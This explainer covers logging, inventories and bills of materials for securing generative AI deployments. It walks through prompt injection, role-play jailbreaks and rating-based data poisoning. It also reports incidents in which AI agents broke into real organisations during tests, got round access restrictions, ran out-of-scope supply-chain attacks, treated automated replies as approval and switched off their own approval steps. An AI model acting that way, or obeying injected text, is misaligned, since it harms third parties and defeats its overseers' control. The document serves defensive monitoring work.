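# Data Management and Logging for Securing Generative AI Deployments

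## What a generative AI deployment is and why its records matter

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or code in response to an input, using patterns it learned in training. Organisations usually run such a model as part of a deployment, which also includes its instructions, data sources, tools, safeguards and users. In security, data management and logging mean keeping track of what a deployment contains, what enters it and what it does, so that people can detect failures and find their causes.

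The definition is wide because harm rarely depends on the model alone. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. They use the term "large language model system" to include the prompts, document search, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators around a language model (a generative model that works in text).

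Two kinds of organisation are usually involved in a deployment. The provider trains the model or serves it to others, and the deployer uses it in its own product or work. One company can be both. When they are separate, each holds part of the evidence about any single event.

### One request, from question to answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of an officer at an Indian insurer who asks an assistant whether a household policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater), and what the status of claim 4471 is. Suppose the insurer built the assistant around a model that a provider hosts and that the insurer's software reaches over the internet.

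The officer types her question into the insurer's application. The insurer now holds the question, her identity and the time, and the claim number can be traced to a particular customer. The application then adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, such as an instruction to answer only from policy documents. The insurer wrote those instructions and holds them, while the provider holds any instructions it adds.

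Next the application searches the insurer's files. It turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and fetches passages with similar embeddings. The insurer holds the files and can record which passages the application fetched. If an outside company computes the embeddings, that company also receives the text.

The application combines the system prompt, the question, any earlier conversation and the passages into the context, which is everything the model receives for one response. Both organisations then have the context, because the insurer assembled it and the provider's servers must process it. The model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, stay with the provider, as does any intermediate reasoning the provider chooses not to send. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*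 that the providers of the current Claude and Gemini models return summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text.

A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the input, the output or both. Either the insurer or the provider can run the filter, and whichever runs it holds the verdict. The model looks up the status of claim 4471 by making a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a service or change data. The insurer's software carries out the lookup and holds the request and the result, but the result goes back into the context, so the provider receives it too. By the time the officer reads the answer and writes "not covered" on the file, copies of this data may be in the conversation history, in a cache that reuses answers for similar questions and in the logs. Darapaneni and colleagues count eight such stores in a typical system, including a short-lived cache at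 the provider that the deployer cannot inspect.

The provider keeps records for its own purposes. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, unless a legal duty or another exception applies. Some features also store "application state", the data they need to complete a task, and business customers can control how long OpenAI keeps it. Some customers use zero data retention, but OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. An insurer that discovers a breach after six weeks should therefore not count on the provider still having the records.

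A deployer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house holds every item in the chain and has to do all the recording itself, sometimes with little logging support from the software. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of programs for running models locally, recommends that the makers of tools such as Ollama and LM Studio add a standard log with full prompts and responses.

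### Three ways to attack it

Prompt injection is text in the context that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe an assistant that summarises a page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden text in the page containing a claim that the user has approved a tip for the page's creator and an instruction to call the assistant's payment tool. This can work because the system prompt, the user's question and the web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content it is only meant to read. Training a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others makes it harder for a user to override the system prompt, but Darapaneni and colleagues note that it does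 not eliminate the problem.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks the model to play an AI without restrictions in a story, then asks how a master thief in the story would explain a common attack on databases, and finally asks for a working script for the character, so that each message passes for fiction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection, which attackers can also use to steal data or misuse tools.

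Data poisoning means planting data in a training set, document store or memory to change what a model does. Zhang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that learns from user ratings. An attacker's network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever the assistant picks a fraudulent flight seller and one star whenever it picks an honest one. The assistant eventually prefers the fraudulent seller, even though none of the ratings contains an instruction.

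Real attacks mix these types, since a planted document can carry an injection. The distinction still helps an investigator because each type leaves evidence in a different place. Evidence of the jailbreak is in the order of the user's messages, evidence of the injection is in a page the user may never have seen, and evidence of the poisoning is in ratings that arrived long before the request that went wrong. A log with only the last question and answer would show the damage in each case but leave out most of the cause.

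### Four kinds of record

Security staff use "records" for several different things. The examples in this table are invented for the insurer's assistant.

| Kind of record | What it holds | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | What happened, in time order | The assistant fetched two passages, looked up claim 4471 and answered | Whether the passages were genuine |
| Inventory | What exists and what it may do | The assistant can read claims but cannot change them | Whether it read a particular claim |
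| Provenance | Where data came from and what anyone did to it since | The underwriting department added the exclusion clause in March | Whether the clause reached the model |
| Test result | What somebody measured under stated conditions | The assistant ignored most planted instructions in a trial | What happened on the day of a real attack |

Inventories and logs are the easiest records to confuse. For an agent, which is a model set up to take actions through tools over several steps, an inventory lists the tools it could use and a log records the ones it did use. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They ask for both sets of tools, because an agent chooses its tools while it runs. They compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

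### The argument for new records

The case for recording more than software has traditionally recorded can be put in three premises.

1. An organisation must be able to detect and explain security failures in its deployment.
2. A model's behaviour depends on its context and on random sampling, so nobody can recover it from the program code.
3. Ordinary application logs leave out the context.

If all three hold, the organisation needs records that its existing software does not give it.

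In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that detection is necessary because all sizeable software has defects, and a deployment adds openings wherever the model interacts with documents, tools or users. They conclude that operators should expect security failures as part of normal operation and monitor for them, as companies already do with their ordinary computers.

Even when a failure has stopped, explaining it matters because different causes need different repairs. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the officer that the policy covers the burst geyser. Either the document search failed to give the model the exclusion clause, or the model had the clause and contradicted it. Darapaneni and colleagues propose to separate the two causes with two scores, one for whether the fetched passages contained what the answer needed and one for whether the answer followed from them. Computing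 either score requires a record of the passages. The researchers tried the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers whose causes they had planted. It attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the model, left 34 undecided, and matched the planted cause 91% of the time. A simulation with planted causes is an easy test, and in live use the scores would come from another model with errors of its own.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given everything in the context. The software typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The program code is the same for every request, so an investigator can learn very little about a particular answer by reading it.

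Gruber and Hilgert tested this in practice by installing OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that acts on its user's computer, in a virtual machine and comparing images of the disk from before and after each action. The same action left different traces even when they held fixed every condition they could control. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead. The researchers attribute the variation to random sampling, small differences in the context that the software assembles, and outside services whose responses change, so turning off random sampling would not make a past run repeatable. They tested only one agent on one operating system, and configuration files and folder layouts did stay the same from run to run. Gruber and Hilgert also warn that even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a single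 explanation of what the agent did. An investigator needs a record of the original output, because running the request again may produce a different one.

Ordinary logs can miss an attack on an AI system. In the insurance case that Darapaneni and colleagues imagine, routine monitoring would show that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not which policy document the assistant fetched or whether a claims note contained a hidden instruction. Microsoft describes a worse case in a security article on monitoring AI systems. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them on, and the email agent forwards confidential documents to outsiders. Every conventional health measure remains normal because nothing crashed and no request returned an error.

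The premise is less true of software built for agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, says that agent logs, unlike conventional logs, have to capture exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents. OpenClaw already saves conversations and tool calls in detail, but Gruber and Hilgert found that it does not store the context as the model received it. They could rebuild earlier versions of some files from the agent's recorded edits, but not changes that a user had made directly. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full context in a tamper-resistant form, since a manipulated context may be gone after the incident.

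### Whether isolation makes records unnecessary

A sceptic can reply that this effort is misplaced, because a log cannot block an attack on its own. If the assistant cannot reach the internet or change a claim, an attacker gains little by hijacking it, whether or not anyone keeps records.

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how often an injection hidden in a document would succeed against successive layers of defence. It succeeds 80% of the time against the model's own training alone, and 42% of the time once filters on input and output are added. Splitting the work between two models cuts the rate to 4.2%, because the model that reads untrusted documents has no permissions and the model that holds the permissions never receives the documents. They assumed the strength of each layer rather than measuring it, so the figures only illustrate the reasoning. The reasoning is sound, though, and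 an organisation that had to choose between narrow permissions and good logs should probably choose narrow permissions.

It can do both, and permissions alone do not prevent every misuse. Microsoft's email agent needs permission to send email to be useful, and the attacker used that permission. Narrowing it, for example to internal addresses, would help, but some harmful uses of a permitted action will nearly always remain.

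The other difficulty is checking that the isolation is really there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which it was missing. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, tests them by having them attack fictional targets, and it told the models in these tests that they had no internet access. Some machines did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that supplied test environments. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded runs in July 2026, it found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six runs. In the most serious incident the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

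The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing the recorded runs. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. But the earliest runs had gone about three months without such a review, so their records had protected no one during that time. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

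## Keeping an inventory of systems, capabilities and permissions

An inventory should include facts such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. The other records depend on the inventory being complete. Staff cannot collect logs from a system they do not know about, and when a flaw in a model or software library is published, they need to know which of their deployments use it. In December 2026, after AI models had broken into a well-defended simulated network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep track of their connected systems and who owns them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief acknowledged that none of his advice was new.

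### A worked entry

An agent needs its own inventory entry, separate from any entry for the model behind it. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) calls for a unique identity, a named owner, a record of approval and a list of the agent's credentials, which are the keys and passwords it uses to reach other systems. If an agent uses an employee's login, investigators will struggle to tell its actions from the employee's.

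The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells customers in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to document how they have configured each AI service and to evaluate the provider's subcontractors. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggested that inventory entries also cover the underlying model and its version, the origin of the data, known problems and who is responsible for oversight.

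Suppose the insurer from the earlier example adds an agent that answers customers by chat. All the details in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and identity | Home-policy chat agent; acts through account CS-02, which nobody else uses |
| Owner | Head of customer service; the payments engineer on duty can shut it off |
| Purpose | Answers questions about home policies and refunds duplicate premiums; does not decide claims |
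| Approval | Risk committee, 2 September 2026, for home policies only |
| Model and version | Hosted model, version of 3 August 2026, medium reasoning setting, system prompt 12 |
| Data sources | Policy documents from the underwriting department; policy and payment records |
| Tools | Search documents, look up a policy, look up payments, refund a payment, change a postal address |
| Credentials | Key P-17 for payments and key R-04 for customer records; both expire on 31 December 2026 |
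| Permissions | Refunds up to ₹2,000 alone, and up to ₹10,000 with a staff member's approval; address changes and record lookups for the current customer only |
| Safeguards | The provider's input filter; the payments service enforces both refund limits; the records service refuses requests about other customers |
| Test results | 20 August 2026, 400 chats with hidden instructions, filter on: the agent attempted a wrongful refund in 6, the limits stopped 4, and 2 went through for less than ₹2,000 |
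| Use in September | 312 refunds, the largest ₹1,850; no address changes |
| Last review | 1 October 2026; next on 1 January 2027, or sooner if the model, tools, data or permissions change |

The entry lists the names of the keys but not the keys themselves, so that someone who steals the inventory can't use it to log in. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends protecting the keys with access controls and encryption. The entry also records which system enforces each limit. A refund limit in the system prompt would be much weaker than one in the payments service, because a prompt injection can make the model ignore the prompt but cannot change that service's code.

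The review date matters because entries go out of date without anyone noticing. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A year seems too long for an agent that pays out money, so the insurer in this example reviews its entry every three months.

### Capability, permission and use

An agent's capabilities, permissions and use are different things, though people often confuse them. Its capabilities are what tests have shown the model can do under stated conditions. Its permissions are what the deployment technically allows it to access or change, and its use is what it has done.

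The model behind the chat agent may well be able to write a program that attacks a payments service, but the insurer has given the agent no tool for running programs. The September logs also show no sign that the agent tried to attack anything. The logs are weak evidence of safety because they cover only one month, when perhaps nobody tried to misuse the agent. If the agent really has no tool for running programs, that is stronger evidence.

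Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's permissions into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. The chat agent has to read payment histories to find duplicate premiums, but the insurer may not want it to infer from them that a customer is in financial trouble. Conventional access control deals only with reading data, and the other three permissions need checks when the agent acts.

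An agent's access can also be much wider than what the operator has authorised. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, AISI meant the agents to attack only those networks but gave them internet access to download tools. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. An inventory entry copied from the instructions would have listed only the simulated networks, even though the agents could also reach the internet.

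The insurer can check for a similar gap without using the model. An engineer uses key P-17 to attempt a refund of ₹10,001. If the refund goes through, the limit is recorded but not enforced, and the permission field is wrong.

Even an accurate list of granted permissions will omit access that a model can gain through software flaws. Goli describes how OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in an internal package-management service to get unauthorized internet access before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. No administrator had granted that access, so it would not have appeared in a list of permissions. A model's capabilities matter even when its permissions are narrow, partly because a more capable model is more likely to find such flaws.

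Usage records help an owner narrow a system's permissions. The chat agent changed no addresses in September, so the owner could remove its address-change tool and lose very little. The records can also show that an agent has changed its own permissions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which reviewers raised 34 serious flags against GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, across 54,218 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, received 73. In one of the Astra cases, an existing inventory entry would have become wrong when the model enabled every available action, switched off the approval step for each one, and then scheduled an automation.

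Thirty-four flags is about one in 1,600 tasks. That is low, but at the same rate an agent handling 100,000 tasks a month would produce about 60 flags. Real work will differ from the simulation, so the actual number could be higher or lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Why a capability needs its test conditions

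A capability entry that lists only a score, such as 62.7%, is close to useless. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games.

The main difference was the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but that cannot explain the gap, because Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort.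 Its scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, and TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% also attributes the harness's effect to the model.

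OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

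A deployer should therefore record the result from the test whose settings are closest to its own. If the insurer's software discards the model's reasoning after each request, the 99.9% score comes from a system built differently from the insurer's. Neither score is much help in predicting whether the chat agent will issue a wrongful refund, so the worked entry includes a test for that.

Test results also depend on how many tokens a model may use on each task, which evaluators usually cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising this cap on short hacking tasks, with task length measured by the time a skilled human would need. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A failure under a low cap is therefore poor evidence that a model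 cannot do something, particularly if an attacker could use more tokens.

The inventory should also record which safeguards are in place. AISI tested several OpenAI models for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. It ran the tests in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra occasionally completed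 attacks on simulated internet targets.

These percentages reflect both capability and inclination. The task did not call for a supply-chain attack, so GPT-5.5's score of zero may mean that it could not complete one or that it never tried. AISI also cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. The results indicate what could happen if Astra's classifiers failed or a jailbreak got past them, but not how often Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack with the classifiers on. To measure that, the insurer would have to run a second test with its own safeguards in place.

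The December advice draws on a simulated-network test whose conditions were reported in unusual detail. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, without planting any route into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and had no security team responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

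The contrast between the models is still informative, because one failed every time where two others always succeeded. Replacing Sol with Astra while leaving every permission unchanged may make a deployment riskier, since the newer model can do more with the same access. Deployers should therefore review permissions when they adopt a new model, even if the agent's job stays the same.

### Bills of materials for AI

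A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. When researchers find a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its lists to see where it uses that component. The two common file formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both record details such as a component's name, version, supplier and licence in machine-readable form, and recent versions of both can also describe AI models and datasets. But most lists leave models out, according to Anchore's *Open source AI models*. Anchore sells software for making these lists, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

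In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of components in a piece of software. The update applies to all software. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that CISA added several fields, including licences and the tool that generated the list, but held off on adding fields specific to AI. For those, it points readers to guidance that the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published in May.

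The G7 guidance groups its fields into seven clusters: metadata, system properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. According to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, the model cluster includes the model's name, version, training properties, licence and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset cluster covers where the training data came from and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or security-relevant information. The security cluster lists protections such as encryption and defences against prompt injection.

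The guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also make bills of materials part of legal compliance, and *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the date it applies in full. Until then, a deployer has to rely mainly on the contract, and the insurer can refuse to buy an AI service unless the provider supplies the list.

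For a closed model, the insurer would have to take much of that list on trust. It can list its own documents, libraries and tools, and the model version it requests. It never holds the model's weights, so it cannot check their hash against the one the provider states. It also cannot inspect the training data or the software on the provider's servers. CISA's new baseline includes a digital signature, which lets a recipient confirm that a list is genuine and unaltered, but not that it is accurate.

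Hosted services are also hard to list because they change constantly and because one company may build a service that another runs. CISA's guidance suggests automated snapshots to avoid writing a new document by hand each time. As another partial substitute, the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that customers obtain the provider's independent audit reports and look for gaps that affect their own use. An auditor may be able to see systems that the customer cannot, but the report describes them only as they were during the audit.

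A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself is better placed, because it can compare the downloaded file's hash with the one the publisher provides. A match confirms that the file is identical to the publisher's, but not that the model is safe, since a publisher can release a poisoned model with a correct hash.

Even a complete and accurate bill of materials lists only parts, and the same parts can behave very differently under different settings, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. A field can show that a deployment has a defence against prompt injection but not how often the defence fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* notes that the G7 document calls such a list "not sufficient" on its own and recommends that organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

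### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI that an organisation has not approved or listed. An employee might paste a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account to get a summary, or a developer might download a model and build it into a product. Shadow AI can also appear without anyone choosing to adopt it, such as when an approved supplier adds an AI assistant to an existing program. In each case the organisation has no inventory entry for the AI, so it probably hasn't set permissions or collected logs for it.

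Security staff can find some of the AI systems in use at a company from data they already have. Network logs show connections from office computers to known AI services, expense claims show subscriptions, and the company's login system lists the outside applications employees have given access to. Staff can also scan source code for keys to AI services and, as Anchore recommends, scan packaged software for model files before the company releases it.

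Each method misses some systems. Office network logs will not include an employee's own phone, and a list of known services will miss a new one. A model that runs entirely on a laptop may make no network connections after it is downloaded. Code from AI assistants is also hard to inventory because, as Trent points out, the assistants routinely add components that never appear in a traditional bill of materials.

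Asking employees can fill some of these gaps, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Someone who only asked a chatbot for a recipe would answer yes to "Have you used an AI tool that the company has not approved?" The question "Have you entered customer data into such a tool?" is closer to the security problem, but employees have more reason to answer it untruthfully. They are more likely to be honest if the organisation promises not to punish past use and offers an approved tool that does the same job. If it bans unapproved tools without offering an alternative, employees may use them on personal phones instead, where the organisation can see even less.

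Agents can also create unlisted systems. In Socket's example, Astra scheduled an automation with every action enabled and no approval step. In a real company, this would be shadow AI, since no person had asked for it to be listed. A survey of employees would not find it, so the company would have to often compare the automations that exist with those in the inventory.

An organisation's inventory of its own AI systems does not cover agents that belong to others. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, which received the notification, did not hear of it until 10 September, according to Goli. Even a complete inventory would not have listed the agent, so only records of activity on the portal could have revealed the access sooner.

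## Logging prompts, outputs and actions

An activity log on the Australian portal could have shown which files the OpenAI agent opened, but only OpenAI could have recorded which instructions the agent was following and what it had read beforehand. A deployer investigating its own agent can have both kinds of record if it set up logging before the incident.

### The fields of a log entry

Each log entry describes one event, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Suppose a company runs an invoicing agent that reads suppliers' emails, compares their invoices with the company's orders and prepares payments. The table shows an invented log entry for one action, in which the agent emails a file to an outside address.

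| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did this happen? | 6 October 2026, 09:14:09 UTC |
| User or trigger | On whose behalf did the agent act? | Automatic job for new mail; no employee involved |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, through which account? | Invoicing agent, account AP-01 |
| Session identifier | Which other tasks belong to the same conversation or job? | S-3304 |
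| Trace and step identifiers | Which steps belong to this task, and where does this one fit? | Trace T-81, step 6, inside step 1 |
| Model and system-prompt version | Which model and standing instructions were in use? | Hosted model, version of 3 August 2026; system prompt 7 |
| Documents in the context | What had the model received to read? | Email M-552; supplier accounts file, version 31 |
| Tool and arguments | What did the model ask for? | Send email; outside address; accounts file attached |
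| Result | What did the tool do? | Mail server accepted the message |
| Filter decisions | Did a safeguard check this step, and with what verdict? | Input filter: pass; output filter: did not run |
| Approval | Who agreed to the action, and to what exactly? | None required |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also recommends recording the user's role and login method and, where possible, the network address or device. These details matter when an attacker uses a stolen employee account to give the agent ordinary-looking requests.

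A provider can switch a model name to a newer model, so the name alone is often too vague for the version field. The entry should record both the identifier the deployer requested and the exact identifier the provider returns with each response.

The filter field needs at least three possible values, such as the "pass", "fail" and "unknown" in Microsoft's logging advice for its hosted OpenAI models. Without "unknown", a filter that crashed could leave the same entry as one that found nothing wrong. Similarly, the document field should distinguish an empty list, meaning the model received no documents, from a missing list, meaning nobody recorded them.

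The log entry for an approval should record what the approver was shown as well as their name. With only the name, an investigator can't tell whether the approver saw the outside address or just a button marked "continue". The entry should also record whether the approver was a person, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as approval in AISI's supply-chain tests.

A deployer also has to decide which events to log. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 groups them into operation (such as software errors and user requests), automated monitoring (such as a detected attack) and human oversight (such as a manual intervention). Failed and refused tool calls should be logged too. An agent that tries five times to open a file it isn't allowed to read has done no damage yet, but someone should probably check what it has been reading.

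There is no settled format for these logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews or adopts it.

### How a trace links entries

The invoicing agent's software records the model calls, the file store records who opened the file, and the mail server records the message. Each system may handle thousands of other requests in the same minute, so matching their entries by time alone is unreliable.

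A trace identifier links the records that different programs keep of the same task. When a task starts, the first program generates a long random number and attaches it to every request it makes for that task. Each program that receives a request copies the number into its own records and passes it on. Every step also gets its own identifier, and its record includes the identifier of the step that contains it. An investigator can then search all the logs for one number and arrange the results as a tree.

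OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for such records. It calls the record of one step a span, which has a start, an end, a name and a set of labelled details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span for a model call after the operation and the requested model, so that different products record the same event under similar names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. The trace for the invoicing task might look like this.

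| Step | Inside step | Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 09:14:02 | Agent run starts | Agent software |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:03 | Agent software reads email M-552 | Agent software |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:04 | Model call; the model asks for the accounts file | Agent software |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:06 | Tool reads the accounts file | Agent software |
| 5 | 1 | 09:14:07 | Model call; the model asks to send an email | Agent software |
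| 6 | 1 | 09:14:09 | Tool sends the email | Agent software |
| 7 | 6 | 09:14:09 | Mail server accepts the message | Mail server |
| 8 | 1 | 09:14:11 | Model call; the model writes its final answer | Agent software |

Step 7 comes from a different machine, and the shared trace identifier connects it to the agent. According to Microsoft's article on monitoring AI systems, staff without traces have to guess which step of an agent's work went wrong.

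The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each recent version. Version 1.37 replaced the label for the provider, `gen_ai.system`, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It also reorganised the chat history, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Version 1.40 added a span for document retrieval, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the name of each tool span. The conventions had the status "Development" in April 2026. OpenTelemetry's notice, *Moved*, now directs readers to a separate repository for them.

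These changes can break security monitoring. A saved search for the old provider label misses records that use the new one, so an alarm built on that search will not fire for them. A deployer should record which version of the conventions its software follows and test its searches after each update.

A trace can also break if one program in the chain fails to pass on the identifier, which makes everything after it appear to be a separate task. The deployer usually can't see the model provider's internal steps, so it should keep the provider's request number in case it needs to ask about a particular call. An attack can also span two tasks, as when an agent saves a planted note to its memory on Monday and acts on it on Thursday. To link the two tasks, each memory item must carry the identifier of the trace that created it.

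### What an investigator can establish

Suppose email M-552 contains instructions, hidden from human readers, for the agent to send the supplier accounts file to an address outside the company for "verification". A week later, a supplier complains that a stranger knows its bank details.

If the company kept only metadata, with tool names but no arguments or text, the investigator can see that the invoicing agent ran at 09:14, used a particular model and system prompt, read a file and then sent an email. The input filter passed everything. If the agent normally sends no emails with attachments, this run stands out, and the investigator can search for others with the same pattern. But the entries do not show which file the agent sent, who received it or why the agent sent it. The mail server's log may identify the recipient.

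A reviewer who read only a log of prompts and answers would conclude that this task had gone well. The prompt was the job's standard request, "Process the new message in the invoices inbox", and the final answer was "Invoice 2207 matches the order and is ready for payment". Together they show that no employee asked for the file to be sent, but they don't include the hidden instruction, which reached the model through the email that the software fetched in step 2.

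A full trace gives the investigator the text of the email and the arguments and results of each tool call. The outside address first appears in the email, and then as the recipient in step 6. The agent opened the accounts file only after reading the email. The investigator can therefore establish what data was sent, where it went, and that the agent had received an instruction to send it there. That is enough to block the address, warn the suppliers and search for other copies of the email.

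The full trace makes the hidden text by far the most likely cause of the leak, but does not strictly prove it. It also does not show whether anyone opened the file or who wrote the email, since an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account.

### Metadata or full content

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, published by the non-profit community Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists 191 testable requirements at three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production.

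*C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)* is a partial Japanese translation of an earlier draft of OWASP's logging chapter. At level 1, the draft requires logging metadata such as the time, user, session, model version, system-prompt version, a hash of the input and the filters' decisions, "without logging prompt or response content by default". At level 2, it allows full content to be logged only when a security-relevant event is detected, or when there is explicit user consent and a documented legal basis. The numbering has since changed, and the wording of the released version 1.0 may differ too.

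In June 2026, Rico Komenda's *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (2026) moved 12 further requirements from other chapters of the standard into the logging chapter. They cover document retrieval, the exact identifier of a hosted model, and records of each agent's identity, authorisation decisions, parameters and outcomes. They also cover each use of an emergency stop and each change an agent makes to itself. If "parameters" includes the recipient and attachment of an email, the invoicing investigator could answer most of their questions from this metadata.

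Logging the full text helps detect attacks, many of which are visible only there. But prompts contain private information, and a log of every prompt is itself worth stealing. Zhang and colleagues want a deployment to monitor raw prompts, retrieved passages and tool outputs. Their checks include searching for phrases that imitate system instructions and counting invisible characters. They also note where a tool's output sits in the context, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end.

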